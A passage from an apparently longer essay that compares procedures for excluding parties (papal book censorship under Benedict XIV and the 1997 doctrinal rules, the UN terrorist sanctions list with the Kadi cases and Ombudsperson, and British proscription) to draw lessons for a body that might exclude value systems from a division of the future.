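Benedict told readers to examine the book calmly and give the cardinals accurate observations, from which the cardinals could decide either way. Readers were not supposed to seek a ban by every possible means. A reader who found that he did not know the subject had to say so and ask for a replacement. Benedict promised that doing this would raise the reader in the pope's opinion.

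Examiners also had to read the whole book and compare its parts, because an author may put something obscurely in one chapter and explain it properly in another. By the same rule, if the utilitarians quote a passage of scripture that praises suffering in their case against the religious community, they would also have to report the passage that lets anyone leave. The rule is harder to apply to a value system than to a book, because a value system has no clear boundaries. It may include scripture, centuries of commentary and the habits of people who have read neither, so the excluding body would have to say in advance which of these it will examine.

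The constitution also told readers to put aside loyalty to their nation, family, religious order and school of thought, and to judge a book only by the settled teaching of the Church. Benedict reminded them that one school often considers an opinion certain while other Catholics reject it, with Rome's knowledge and permission. The utilitarians need a similar reminder, since they may treat their own theory of value as part of the criterion all the parties agreed on.

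Benedict thought fairness required readers to take an ambiguous passage in a good sense, as far as they could, if its author was a Catholic with a sound reputation. This works like a modest burden of proof, because doubt about the meaning counts in the author's favour. If the rule were extended to outsiders, it would help them more than it helped Catholics, whose vocabulary the readers already knew.

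Benedict's constitution set no standard of proof for the cardinals to meet before condemning a book. Canon lawyers did use one elsewhere. Boudinhon, discussing when a reader incurs excommunication for reading a heretic's book, insists that appearances and probabilities are not enough in penal matters and that one must reach moral certainty.

Benedict was notably severe on authors who described condemned doctrines without refuting them and said that they were only reporting what others thought. He considered this a new kind of seduction and told readers to have such books corrected or banned, whatever the author had intended. If an excluding body adopted a rule like this, anyone who explained an accused value system fairly would risk being excluded too, and the accused would have trouble finding witnesses.

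### The hearing that Benedict wished for

The provisions of the constitution differ a good deal in force.

| Provision | Force |
|---|---|
| A written opinion with page references | Required |
| A second reader before a ban on a Catholic's book | Required |
| The pope's approval | Required |
| Reading the whole book, declining unfamiliar subjects, setting party loyalty aside | Strongly urged, then covered by a general order to observe the constitution |
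| Banning a respected Catholic's book only "until corrected" | Established custom, to follow unless something serious stood in the way |
| Telling the author what to correct before publishing a ban of this kind | Required, once the cardinals had chosen it |
| Hearing the author, or appointing a consultor to defend the book | Something the pope "greatly" wished |
| Showing the readers' observations to an author who asked for them | Permitted, with the names of the denouncer and the reader removed |

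The wish for a hearing applied only to distinguished Catholics whose books could be useful once corrected. The Congregation should either hear an author who wanted to defend the book or appoint one of its consultors to defend it.

Benedict gave two reasons for not requiring the hearing. The first was that Rome was judging the book and protecting its readers, so any damage to the author's name was only indirect. The second was that one should believe the censors had not overlooked anything the author could have said. The first reason does not apply to value systems, because excluding one directly takes away its holders' share. The second takes for granted that the censors missed nothing, which is what a hearing is supposed to test. Mill criticised this kind of assumption of infallibility a century later.

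The ban "until corrected" gave authors more practical help. The Congregation held back the decree while the author, or anyone acting for him, learned what to delete or change. If he published a corrected edition, the Congregation withdrew the decree, unless many copies of the first edition were already in circulation, in which case it banned only that edition. A similar stage could help a value system facing exclusion. The religious community might guarantee in writing that anyone can leave, and the parties would then have no reason to exclude it.

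### What Wolf found in the archives

Wolf first saw the files in 1992, and the Vatican opened them to other researchers in 1998. His project at the University of Münster has since catalogued the examinations, including those that did not end in a ban.

Historians have asked whether the constitution of 1753 changed anything. Wolf and Bernward Schmidt raise the question in their annotated edition, *Benedikt XIV. und die Reform des Buchzensurverfahrens* (2010). Benedict claimed that Rome had long followed this procedure or an equivalent one. He called the second reader an old custom and took the Inquisition's steps from a decree of 1750. But he was defending his tribunals against their critics, so he had a reason to exaggerate how well they had always worked. The text itself looks largely like codified custom. Writing it down still mattered, because anyone could now read what the censors were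 supposed to do. But the examinations were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the censors followed the rules.

The hearing Benedict wanted seems to have been rare. *America* reports that Rome neither told authors that it was examining their books nor invited them to defend them. The Vatican's own Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith says that, as late as 1965, one of the major criticisms of the system was that authors could not defend their work. Critics would probably not have been making that complaint two centuries after Benedict if such hearings had become normal practice.

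Wolf's team estimates that Rome examined about twice as many works as it banned, according to Expatica's *Vatican opens up secrets of forbidden books list* (2005), so the congregation did not simply ban every book denounced to it. This does not show that it usually chose correctly, and Expatica also reports that the assessments were sometimes random.

*Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel, shows how much could depend on the second reader. Rome ignored the book until an Italian translation reached the Papal States. Someone then denounced it as Protestant poison because Stowe was supposedly a Quaker, though her father was a Calvinist minister. In 1853 one consultor argued for a ban and, as Expatica reports, took the novel for a coded call to revolution. He had apparently not read it, which broke one of Benedict's clearest rules. Another consultor, who had read it in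 English, argued that Catholics also wanted to end slavery because they believed that all people descend from Adam and Eve, and he cited popes who had condemned the slave trade. The congregation dropped the case.

Leopold von Ranke, a Protestant, published his history of the popes between 1834 and 1836, and it sold well in several languages. In 1841 Pope Gregory XVI ordered it onto the Index, as the University of Münster's *Rankes 'Päpste' auf dem Index* recounts. Whatever the book's faults, the pope had a conflict of interest as the final judge of a history of the papacy. The utilitarians would have a similar conflict if they helped to judge the religious community, because they would receive half of its galaxies.

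Another consultor saved Adolph Knigge's guide to good manners by pointing out that banning such a book would make the Church look ridiculous. John Zahm, a priest and scientist at the University of Notre Dame, withdrew his book on evolution to escape a ban. A list of banned books omits books like Zahm's, so it understates how much the procedure suppressed.

The archives also show that cases reached the censors unevenly. Wolf's team found no examination of Darwin. The censors studied *Mein Kampf* for years and never banned it, although in 1934 they had banned a book by the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg. Wolf told the magazine *America* that they hesitated to condemn the head of a lawful government because Catholic doctrine held that state authority comes from God. Later in the year that Wolf gave this explanation, however, Expatica reported that the historians were still unsure why the examination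 had ended. If Wolf's explanation is right, the view that most deserved condemnation escaped it partly because its author had power. A body deciding whether to exclude a value system may be similarly tempted to examine weak parties thoroughly and leave dangerous ones alone.

### Bans without reasons

Rome's decrees named the banned books but seldom gave reasons. Boudinhon concludes from this that Catholics must presume a listed book is gravely harmful until they have evidence that it isn't.

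Boudinhon could sometimes find evidence that a banned book was harmless. The Index banned one volume of papal documents, printed in Lyon in 1673, until the publisher added a missing papal bull from 1665. Because the entry stated the defect, Boudinhon could see that the volume was harmless and argue that nobody committed a grave sin by using it. Most entries did not state the defect, so a trivial ban looked the same as a serious one.

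Unexplained bans were also hard to lift. Two centuries after the Jansenist controversy, a dispute among Catholics about grace, many of its pamphlets were still on the list, though Boudinhon thought they had only historical interest. If nobody records the reason for an exclusion, it is hard to show later that the reason no longer applies. This matters even more for an exclusion meant to last thousands of years.

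Rome also kept it secret when it cleared a book. An author therefore could not defend a book by pointing out that the censors had cleared a similar one, or learn the limits from earlier cases.

All this time the Church had its reasons on file, with page numbers. It could have published them with the readers' names removed, as the secretary did before showing the observations to an author. But an author had to ask for the observations, and one who had never heard of the examination was unlikely to ask. Of the five questions that apply to every case, Rome did best on the one about testing evidence, though only its own staff did the testing.

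### The end of the Index and the rules of 1997

The constitution of 1753 outlasted the Congregation of the Index, the office it was mainly written for. Leo XIII replaced the other rules on forbidden books in 1897 but kept Benedict XIV's procedure. In 1917 Benedict XV merged the Congregation into the Holy Office, as the Inquisition was by then called. In December 1965 Paul VI renamed the Holy Office the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith and gave every accused author a right to a defence. Cardinal Ottaviani, who ran it, announced in June 1966 that the Index no longer had the force of law, though he thought it should still guide Catholic consciences. A decree that November repealed the prohibitions and their penalties.

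The new office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, adopted a procedure in *The Norms for doctrinal investigation* (1971). It gave the author a month to answer and created a *relator pro auctore*, who spoke for the author inside the Congregation. The Congregation's *Regulations for Doctrinal Examination* (1997) extended the author's time to three months and gave him the right to choose an adviser, with the approval of his bishop (or his superior, if he belongs to a religious order).

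The ordinary examination under the 1997 rules has two phases. In the first, the Congregation appoints at least two experts to assess the text and a speaker to present its merits, help interpret it and judge its influence. The speaker may see the whole file. He opens the meeting of consultors and can answer their criticisms, but he leaves before they vote on whether the text contains errors. The Congregation's cardinals and bishops then decide which objections to put to the author, and the pope considers their decision.

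The author joins the process in the second phase. He now has a right to reasons, and he receives a list of the propositions at issue, with arguments and the documents he needs for his defence. He must reply in writing, and he may also meet the Congregation's delegates, with his adviser taking part. If the reply contains something truly new, the case can go back to the consultors. The Congregation then decides whether the matter is closed and whether to publish the result, and the public still has no right to reasons.

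### Objections to the 1997 rules

An obvious objection is that the accuser chooses the defender. De Paolis, a consultor to the Congregation, defended the rules in *Canonical Observations on the New Regulations* (1997). He replied that at this stage the Congregation is only trying to understand the author and has not yet decided whether to act. But important steps are taken in this first phase, which weakens his reply. By the time the author hears the charges, the consultors have voted, the members have chosen their objections and the pope has considered them. The same members then judge whether the author's reply is sufficient, and their decision goes back to the pope for approval. The speaker is also a poor substitute for an advocate, since his judgment of the text's influence may count against the author.

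De Paolis also argued that nobody can accuse the Congregation of haste, because so many people take part over so many years. He counted the author's bishop as a safeguard because the bishop assists the author throughout. But the rules bind the bishop to secrecy about the consultors' meeting, so he may hear the whole case against the author and be unable to warn the author about it. The Congregation or the pope also appoints nearly everyone who reviews the text.

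The rules also allow an urgent procedure when a text is "clearly and certainly erroneous" and could do grave harm. A commission identifies the errors, and if the Congregation and the pope agree, the author has two months to correct them. No one is appointed to speak for him, and he submits a written explanation only if his bishop thinks it necessary. De Paolis defended the procedure by saying that the error in such cases is already plain and that the author still has some chance to respond. In an emergency, an excluding body might need to freeze a dangerous party's resources before it can hold a full hearing, but a temporary freeze would deal with the danger without treating the charge as proven. The urgent procedure, like Benedict's exception for heretics, removes the safeguards when the judges feel sure, which is also when they are least likely to notice a mistake.

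Finally, if the Congregation finds that an author has committed heresy and has not corrected the errors, it can declare him excommunicated, and he cannot appeal. De Paolis pointed out that under church law a heretic incurs this penalty automatically, so the Congregation only declares what has already happened. He thought a separate trial after such a careful examination would be mere legalism and could delay an urgent matter indefinitely. His argument assumes that the examination reached the right answer, which an appeal would check. The pope's involvement makes an appeal even harder, because the Church has no higher judge. An excluding body can avoid that difficulty by keeping its highest authority out of the first decision.

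## The United Nations terrorist sanctions list: the Kadi cases and the Ombudsperson

Like the pope, the UN Security Council has no court above it. Its sanctions committee for Al-Qaida and ISIL (also called Islamic State) keeps a list of people and organisations whose property every UN member must freeze. All fifteen Council members sit on this committee, so the highest authority takes part in the first decision. The list is a useful comparison because states with very different values run it together, and because they use it to prevent harm rather than to punish. The comparison is imperfect because the list targets support for particular organisations rather than a creed, and because a government can unfreeze a bank account far more easily than anyone could return a settled galaxy.

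### How a name gets onto the list

The Security Council started this sanctions system in 1999 with resolution 1267, which was aimed at the Taliban, and later extended it to Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida and ISIL. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), a state proposing a name sends the Council's sanctions committee a "statement of case" with as much detail as possible and marks the parts that the committee may release. The committee decides by consensus, which means only that no member objects (Abdulghany, 2026, *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions*). Nobody hears the person before the committee decides. Since 2008 the committee has had to publish a summary of its reasons, based on the material that the proposing state agreed to release.

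The criterion covers anyone who helps to finance, plan or carry out the group's acts, supplies it with arms, recruits for it, or otherwise supports it or any "splinter group or derivative" of it. States must freeze a listed person's assets, ban the person from travelling and keep arms from them. Under the UN Charter, these duties override a state's obligations under other treaties. The European Union carries out the freeze for its members by adding the person's name to an EU regulation. People can challenge EU regulations in EU courts, which gave Yassin Kadi a way to fight his listing.

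### Kadi's first case

Kadi was a Saudi businessman with interests in Bosnia and Albania. On 12 October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, the U.S. Treasury designated him as a terrorist. The UN committee listed him five days later at the United States' request, and the EU followed within two days, although nobody had shown him any evidence.

Kadi sued in December 2001, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in 2005. It held that it could not review a regulation that merely carried out a Security Council resolution, except for compliance with the few rules of international law that bind everyone, including the Security Council.

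In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this decision. It held that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, whoever requested it, and that the EU had violated Kadi's right to defend himself, his right to a court and his right to property. The judges accepted that a warning before a first listing would give people time to move their money, so the authority could give its reasons and hear the person at the time of listing or as soon as possible afterwards. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake.

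On 21 October 2008 the UN committee released a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi. The European Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to respond. He replied that the Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had each decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him, and he asked to see the evidence. The Commission listed him again on 28 November and did not answer his comments until 8 December. It could not have shown him the evidence because it had never seen any, only the summary.

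The General Court annulled the new listing in 2010, finding that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights only in a "purely formal and superficial sense". The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other member states supported them.

### The 2013 test

Kadi won again in 2013, but the Court of Justice used different reasoning from the General Court, which had treated the failure to hand over the evidence as a violation in itself. The Court of Justice disagreed because the Commission could not hand over evidence it did not have. It instead considered whether the reasons given for listing Kadi were adequately supported without that evidence.

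Under the 2013 test, the authority must give the person at least the summary of reasons, let them answer it, and examine the answer carefully and impartially. The reasons must be individual, specific and concrete. If the person goes to court, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded; the person does not have to prove them unfounded. The judges check both whether the alleged facts are true and whether they would justify a listing. However, a single reason can sustain the listing if it is specific, substantiated and sufficient in itself, even if every other reason fails.

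The authority may not withhold secret evidence from the judges, who decide whether there is a good reason to keep it from the person. If there isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose it to the person, the judges ignore it. If there is, the judges can give the person a summary, and they must consider how far the person's inability to answer the evidence weakens it. If the authority produces no evidence, the judges decide on the summary of reasons, the person's reply and the authority's response to that reply.

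This suits an excluding body well. A party can protect a sensitive source, but it must then either show the evidence to a judge or not rely on it. The test is less helpful on the standard of proof, because the judges did not say how probable the allegation has to be. They required a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and accepted that a listing may rest on justified suspicion.

### The five allegations

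The UN committee's summary made five allegations against Kadi, which the court examined separately.

| Allegation | Kadi's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which worked under a forerunner of Al-Qaida and joined Al-Qaida in 2001 | The foundation did famine relief and had closed by 1998 | Specific, but no evidence of the terrorist links |
| In 1992 he hired Shafiq Al-Ayadi, who had agreements with bin Laden, on the advice of an Al-Qaida financier | He hired Al-Ayadi to help refugees and knew of no such links | Specific, but too old to justify a listing in 2008 |
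| In 1995 the leader of a militant group said that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man and had given the fighters nothing | Specific, but no evidence that the statement was accurate |
| He part-owned a Sarajevo bank where people "may have" planned an attack on a U.S. facility | He bought the shares as an investment, and auditors' reports showed no terrorist funding | Specific, but no evidence of the planning |
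| His Albanian firms passed money to extremists or employed them | The claim was too vague to answer | Not specific: no firms, dates or extremists named |

The first allegation was damaging, but its detail helped Kadi. It named a foundation and a year, so he could produce documents showing that the foundation had already closed. The Commission answered that a foundation might keep its legal personality after it stops work, and so could still have joined Al-Qaida. That is possible, but nobody offered evidence that it had happened.

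The second allegation came closest to succeeding. Kadi agreed that he had hired Al-Ayadi, and the judges thought this might have justified listing him in 2002. By 2008 the episode was sixteen years old, and no newer evidence supported the allegation. An exclusion meant to last for thousands of years would need a similar rule. If the case against the religious community rests on what its founders preached, somebody should have to show that their descendants still believe it.

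The Commission also said that the militant's statement and the supposed meetings at the bank each partly corroborated the view that Kadi had misused his position. The court's method left little room for allegations to support one another, which could be a mistake in other cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone funds terrorism, and investigators find three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if the person does as if they don't. One piece raises the probability only to 25%, but all three raise it to 75%. Judges who considered each piece alone would miss this. But the allegations against Kadi all came from one summary, and nobody produced any evidence behind it, so combining them did not make them more probable.

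The judges found that nobody had substantiated the case against Kadi, but they did not find him innocent. Their judgment also covered only the EU's freeze, since no EU court can remove a name from the UN's list.

### Should courts defer to the Security Council?

The governments that lost had serious arguments. The UN Charter gives the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and obliges states to carry out its decisions. If each region's courts re-examine each name, the list will no longer apply everywhere, and terrorists can move money to wherever a court has lifted the freeze. A state that belongs to both the UN and the EU may then have to disobey one of them. The governments pointed out that a listing is a judgment about future danger, often based on intelligence that foreign agencies will not share. They wanted judges to intervene only where the authority had made a manifest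 error. They added that the freeze was temporary and allowed exceptions, and that the UN had improved its procedures.

The Court of Justice replied that it was reviewing an EU measure and left the Security Council's authority intact. This is legally correct but not very satisfying, because a state that obeys the judgment still fails to do what the Security Council ordered. The court's other answers are better. It had already allowed for prevention by letting one good reason sustain a listing. But by 2010 the measures had affected Kadi for almost ten years. A freeze of that length disrupts a person's work and family life, and the public comes to regard them as a terrorist. The UN also offered nothing equivalent to a court, as the European Court of Human Rights had concluded in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012). If EU judges had deferred, nobody independent would have checked the facts.

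The governments are still partly right. An intelligence agency may prefer to let a dangerous person's assets be unfrozen rather than reveal its source, even to a judge. This is a real drawback of the 2013 test, and it counts as wrongful admission. Deference would avoid it, but only by protecting every listing equally, because anyone not allowed to see the file cannot tell a listing backed by excellent secret evidence from one backed by nothing.

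Parties who divide the future could run into the same conflict if one body made the exclusions and everyone else had to enforce them. If each party could review the evidence for itself, an excluded group would look for the party most sympathetic to it. A single reviewer that all the parties accept in advance would remove most of this problem, and could apply the 2013 test.

### How the Ombudsperson works

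In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, the Security Council created an Office of the Ombudsperson through resolution 1904. Until then, listed people seeking removal could only apply to a "focal point", which had opened in 2007. The Ombudsperson investigates each request and reports to the committee. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, took the post in January 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022). The case files in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) and *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025) show how long each step takes.

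1. **Petition.** The listed person or group applies directly, with or without a lawyer, and their name stays confidential. Someone who applies a second time has to supply additional information.
2. **Information gathering.** The Ombudsperson asks the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home state for information and documents. In recent cases this usually took six months.
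3. **Dialogue.** The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, preferably in person, and often meets the authorities in the petitioner's country. This usually took four months.
4. **Report.** The committee receives a comprehensive report on the evidence. States that supplied information now receive it too.
5. **Recommendation.** The Ombudsperson presents the report and recommends that the committee remove the name or keep it.
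6. **Decision.** If the recommendation is to remove the name, it takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member sends the matter to the Security Council.

The last rule dates from resolution 1989 (2011) and reversed the effect of disagreement. Before then, the committee had to agree unanimously to remove a name, so one state out of fifteen could keep somebody on the list. Now the person comes off if the members cannot agree. This default is visible in the files. The committee removed Yassine Chekkouri 63 days after Malanjum presented his report, and Lionel Dumont after exactly 60. In the three refusals from the same period, it decided on the day of the presentation.

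Kadi's lawyers said that this still fell short of a right. A single member can refer a case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto the removal. But a state that does this has to act openly against an independent report, which is harder than quietly withholding consent. An excluding body could copy the default and drop the referral. It could go further and let every exclusion lapse unless its members vote to renew it.

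### What a petitioner has to overcome

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This standard is close to reasonable grounds to believe, and weaker than a preponderance of the evidence. On the earlier formula, a threshold below one half implies that wrongful exclusion is the less harmful mistake. If a 30% probability counted as a reasonable and credible basis, for example, the standard would imply that wrongly listing someone does three sevenths as much harm as wrongly leaving someone off. A threshold that low may be acceptable for a freeze that a review can end within about a year, but it would be far too low for an exclusion that nobody could undo.

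Malanjum looks only at whether the listing is justified now. He relies on the information gathered during his review and makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it added the name. He is not bound by the findings of national courts, because those courts may have answered a different question under a different standard. Once the petitioner has given an account, Malanjum expects the states that support the listing to answer it with more than the published summary. This resembles the burden of proof in the 2013 test, though he cannot compel anyone to reply.

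The focus on the present helps people who supported Al-Qaida and have since left it. It does less for people who never supported it, because they come off the list without anyone telling them that the committee was wrong. A court that annuls a listing treats it as though it had never existed, which the Court of Justice valued because it can help restore a person's reputation. An excluding body should offer both remedies, so that the religious community does not have to pretend it has reformed if it never met the criterion.

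### The record

Malanjum reports that by 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions and the committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and denying 33. These decisions removed 67 people and 28 entities, such as companies and charities, from the list. A lawyer helped the petitioner in 64 of the 112 cases.

The 69% success rate is not the share of names listed by mistake, because people with a good case are more likely to apply and some successful applicants had probably changed since the committee listed them. The rate is still striking, because the states that wanted to keep a name on the list only had to show a reasonable and credible basis for keeping it, and in most decided cases they could not.

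The success rate of petitions has also fallen. The UN Security Council (2018) counted 57 petitions granted and 17 denied by August 2018. Since then the committee has granted 15 and denied 16. The weakest listings may have been removed first, or states may now prepare better cases, but the totals don't show which. All 28 entities had left the list by 2018, so every later successful petition came from an individual. The office therefore has little recent experience of judging whether an organisation has changed, which would be closer to judging a value system.

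Few people apply to the office, which received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024 and accepted only one in the next six months. Malanjum thinks that many listed people may not know that they can petition, or even that they are on the list, so he has asked governments to tell them. He has also tried to recruit lawyers who will work without pay. Stewart's five questions about contesting a decision presuppose that the person knows about it, which an excluding body should not take for granted.

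### Silence, secrecy and money

The Ombudsperson depends on states for most of the evidence, and some do not reply. In the two cases that closed between March and September 2024, seven states never answered Malanjum's requests, and others sent only an opinion on whether the name should stay. In the next six months, only one state failed to reply, across three cases. If the state that proposed the listing does not reply, that should help the petitioner, because there is less evidence to contradict the petitioner's account. But a state that has investigated the petitioner and found nothing can harm them by not replying. Kadi's best documents came from three countries that had dropped their inquiries.

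Secret evidence is a harder problem to solve. By March 2025 the Ombudsperson's office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one made for a particular case, while the UN has 193 member states. When a state does share a file, the Ombudsperson must follow that state's confidentiality rules. The petitioner may therefore lose because of a document they cannot read, and they have no special advocate to read and challenge it for them. EU judges can at least disregard evidence that an authority withholds without good reason.

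Petitioners used to receive only a summary of the information at the end of the process. Since resolution 2734 (2024), they receive the comprehensive report, whether they win or lose, with deletions for security. Malanjum describes the report as a nearly complete account, including the reasons for the recommendation. This is a considerable improvement, but the report still arrives after the decision. One man whose petition the committee refused on 7 October 2024 got the report on 31 October, too late to correct any mistakes in it except by petitioning again.

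The public cannot read the reports, and the office never names petitioners who lose. A lawyer preparing a new petition therefore can't learn which arguments worked before, just as Catholic authors could not learn from the books that Rome had quietly cleared. Malanjum has suggested publishing edited reports when a petitioner wins, but he worries that states will share less information if they expect publication. The office could avoid most of this risk by publishing the reasoning and leaving out the evidence.

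The office's independence is also a concern. The Ombudsperson has no deputy and works on a consultant's contract that depends on approval of the budget. In one recent case, Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness because the UN was short of cash. The committee gave him two more months and he made the trip later, but slow translation has delayed other cases. He has also found it necessary to write that states should not try to "influence or coax" him. In March 2025 he announced that he would resign from 1 October.

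The Ombudsperson's office is temporary, and its survival depends on the body whose decisions it examines. Resolution 2734 extended it until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. If the parties to a moral trade want a reviewer who can tell them they are wrong, they should fund the post in advance and for as long as any exclusion lasts.

### Leaving the list by other routes

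Ahmad al-Sharaa came off the list without the Ombudsperson's involvement. He had led Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an armed group that grew out of Al-Qaida's Syrian branch, and became Syria's president after the Assad regime fell in December 2024. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2025) shows that he was still listed on 16 October 2025, when the committee edited his entry. The next month the Security Council removed him and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, by resolution 2799, with fourteen members in favour and China abstaining. In February 2026 the committee removed the group by consensus.

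Any of the fifteen members can block a removal in the committee, but a resolution needs only nine votes and no veto. In that respect the resolution was a lower procedural threshold than the committee's consensus, although Abdulghany describes it as a higher one. China had said early in 2025 that conditions were not ready for delisting the group, mainly because Syria's new army included Uyghur fighters. China asked for a removal that would expire unless the Security Council reviewed it, but did not get one.

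The removals had some basis in fact. The group had announced its dissolution, UN monitors had seen no active links between it and Al-Qaida by mid-2025, and Syria had joined the coalition against ISIL. The removals also had a practical reason, since other governments could hardly help rebuild Syria while they had to freeze its president's assets and stop him at the border. If names could never be removed for political reasons, the list would get in the way of peace agreements.

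The group came off the list about fourteen months after Assad fell, and Chekkouri waited fourteen months from the start of his case, so political power did not make removal much faster. Chekkouri had to satisfy an independent investigator who examined the evidence, whereas al-Sharaa needed enough governments to want him removed. A person who does not govern a country cannot use the political route. If the parties to a division of the future allow exclusions to be lifted for political reasons, they should at least publish the reasons for each decision, so that weaker groups in the same position can rely on them.

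A state can also withdraw a name that it proposed. In October 2026 the committee removed three men in this way, according to a notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). One had raised funds for Al-Qaida's Syrian branch, and the other two were listed as regional leaders of the branch. The notice cites the state's request but gives no reason for it. Perhaps the state thought the listings made little sense once the group itself had been removed from the list, but other people listed for the same connection would have to guess the reason.

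People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson. This includes the Taliban, who used to share a list with Al-Qaida but now have a separate one under resolution 1988. Two people could face similar evidence and penalties, but only one would get an independent investigation, because the Security Council had listed them under different resolutions.

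## British proscription: from the People's Mojahedin to Palestine Action

In Britain, a minister decides to ban an organisation, Parliament approves the ban, and judges can overturn it. This process, called proscription, therefore has the independent check that the UN list lacks. In 2007 a tribunal went through the evidence against the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that no reasonable minister could have kept it banned. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the ban on Palestine Action, which damages the premises of arms companies, and gave great weight to the minister's judgment. In both cases the judges had to decide what to do about a group that might turn to violence later, not whether a set of beliefs was tolerable. A body that excludes value systems will face the same problem.

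### How a ban works

Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary (Britain's interior minister) may ban an organisation that she believes is "concerned in terrorism". The Court of Appeal explained in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) that an organisation meets this test if it commits or takes part in terrorism, prepares for it, promotes or encourages it, or is otherwise concerned in it. Terrorism includes serious damage to property as well as serious violence, if the purpose is both to influence the government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The Home Secretary must have reasonable grounds for her belief, but nobody has to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

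The minister does not have to ban an organisation that meets the test. Under a published policy, the minister also considers the nature and scale of its activities, the threat it poses to Britain and to British nationals abroad, its presence in Britain, and the need to support other countries against terrorism.

Both Houses of Parliament must then approve an order, although in urgent cases the minister can act first. Combining several organisations in one order weakens this safeguard. The order that banned Palestine Action also banned two others, so members had to accept or reject all three together. If an excluding body needs approval for its decisions, it should have to seek it for one value system at a time.

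A ban creates several criminal offences.

| Offence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Belonging to the organisation, or claiming to | 14 years |
| Inviting support for it, arranging a meeting to support it, or expressing a supportive opinion while reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it | 14 years |
| Wearing or displaying something that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support | 6 months |
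| Raising, providing or handling money for it | 14 years |

"Support" includes intellectual endorsement of the organisation itself, but people may still argue for its aims. Police guidance quoted in the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) says calling for the closure of Elbit Systems, the arms company Palestine Action most wants to shut down, is not an offence. Sending money to a fund for overturning the ban is not an offence either. This distinction would be harder to draw for a value system, which consists largely of its aims.

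The guidance also says that people may disagree with the ban. But the judges accepted that the offences could cause real problems for civil liberties groups, and warned that a general campaign against proscription might turn into a campaign against one particular ban. Mill allowed fallible people to act on their judgment only while others remained free to contest it. To meet his condition, a body that excludes a value system would have to protect arguments for readmitting that particular system, and say so clearly enough that people were not afraid to make them.

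A banned organisation, or anyone affected by the ban, can ask the Home Secretary to lift it. If the Home Secretary refuses, they can appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a tribunal that can see secret evidence, and then to the Court of Appeal. The Commission applies the principles of judicial review, so it examines whether the refusal was lawful and reasonable rather than making the decision again.

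### The People's Mojahedin

The People's Mojahedin fought the Shah of Iran and then the Islamic Republic that replaced him, and for years it had military bases in Iraq. Britain banned it in March 2001. In June 2006, thirty-five MPs and peers asked the Home Secretary to lift the ban. He refused because he thought that stopping attacks was different from renouncing terrorism, and that a group that had stopped for practical reasons might start again.

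The parliamentarians appealed to the Commission, which examined both public and secret material. Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers, handled the secret material on their behalf. The group had decided in mid-2001 to end its military campaign in Iran, and the Commission found no attacks after August 2001. American-led forces had disarmed its fighters in Iraq in 2003, and there was no evidence that it had tried to rearm. Its members in Iraq had each signed a statement rejecting terrorism.

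On 30 November 2007 the Commission held that the refusal was "perverse", which in English law means that no reasonable minister could have refused on the evidence. Judges seldom say this about a decision on national security. The Commission thought it could because it had seen all the relevant material, including the intelligence, and so could not assume the minister knew something it didn't.

In May 2008 the Court of Appeal refused the Home Secretary permission to appeal. The judges agreed that whether an organisation is concerned in terrorism is essentially a question of fact, which calls for close scrutiny. They rejected the government's reading of the test, holding that a group is not concerned in terrorism merely because its leaders might return to violence one day, if it cannot carry out attacks, is not trying to become able to, and does not encourage others to do so. A group that pauses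 for tactical reasons and keeps its weapons can still be concerned in terrorism. The judges found no reliable evidence, public or secret, that the People's Mojahedin intended to resume violence. The ban ended in June 2008, two years after the request to lift it.

This is a sensible rule for an organisation that wants to hold meetings and raise money. It is less safe for dividing the future, because a party's share may give it the capacity it lacks. A group that wants to fill a galaxy with unwilling sufferers, but cannot do so today, would pass the 2008 test. An excluding body would have to ask what the group could do once it had its share. It should still require evidence of a present intention, not just the possibility that a peaceful community may change its mind.

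### The Mojahedin's cases in Europe

The European Union had frozen the group's funds in 2002, relying on the British ban. It had put the group on its own list, separate from the UN list that included Kadi, so EU judges could review the listing without seeming to review the Security Council. In December 2006 the EU's General Court annulled the freeze because the Council of ministers had given the group neither reasons nor a hearing. The Council then gave reasons and kept the group on the list.

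After the Commission ruled in Britain, the Council renewed the freeze again. The General Court annulled that renewal in October 2008 because the Council had not properly explained why the British ruling made no difference. By then Britain had lifted its ban, and the Council had based the freeze on a French criminal investigation instead of the British decision. The General Court annulled that freeze too, in December 2008, because the Council had not shown the group the new material before relying on it and France had refused to let even the judges see part of the file. The Council removed the group from its list in January 2009.

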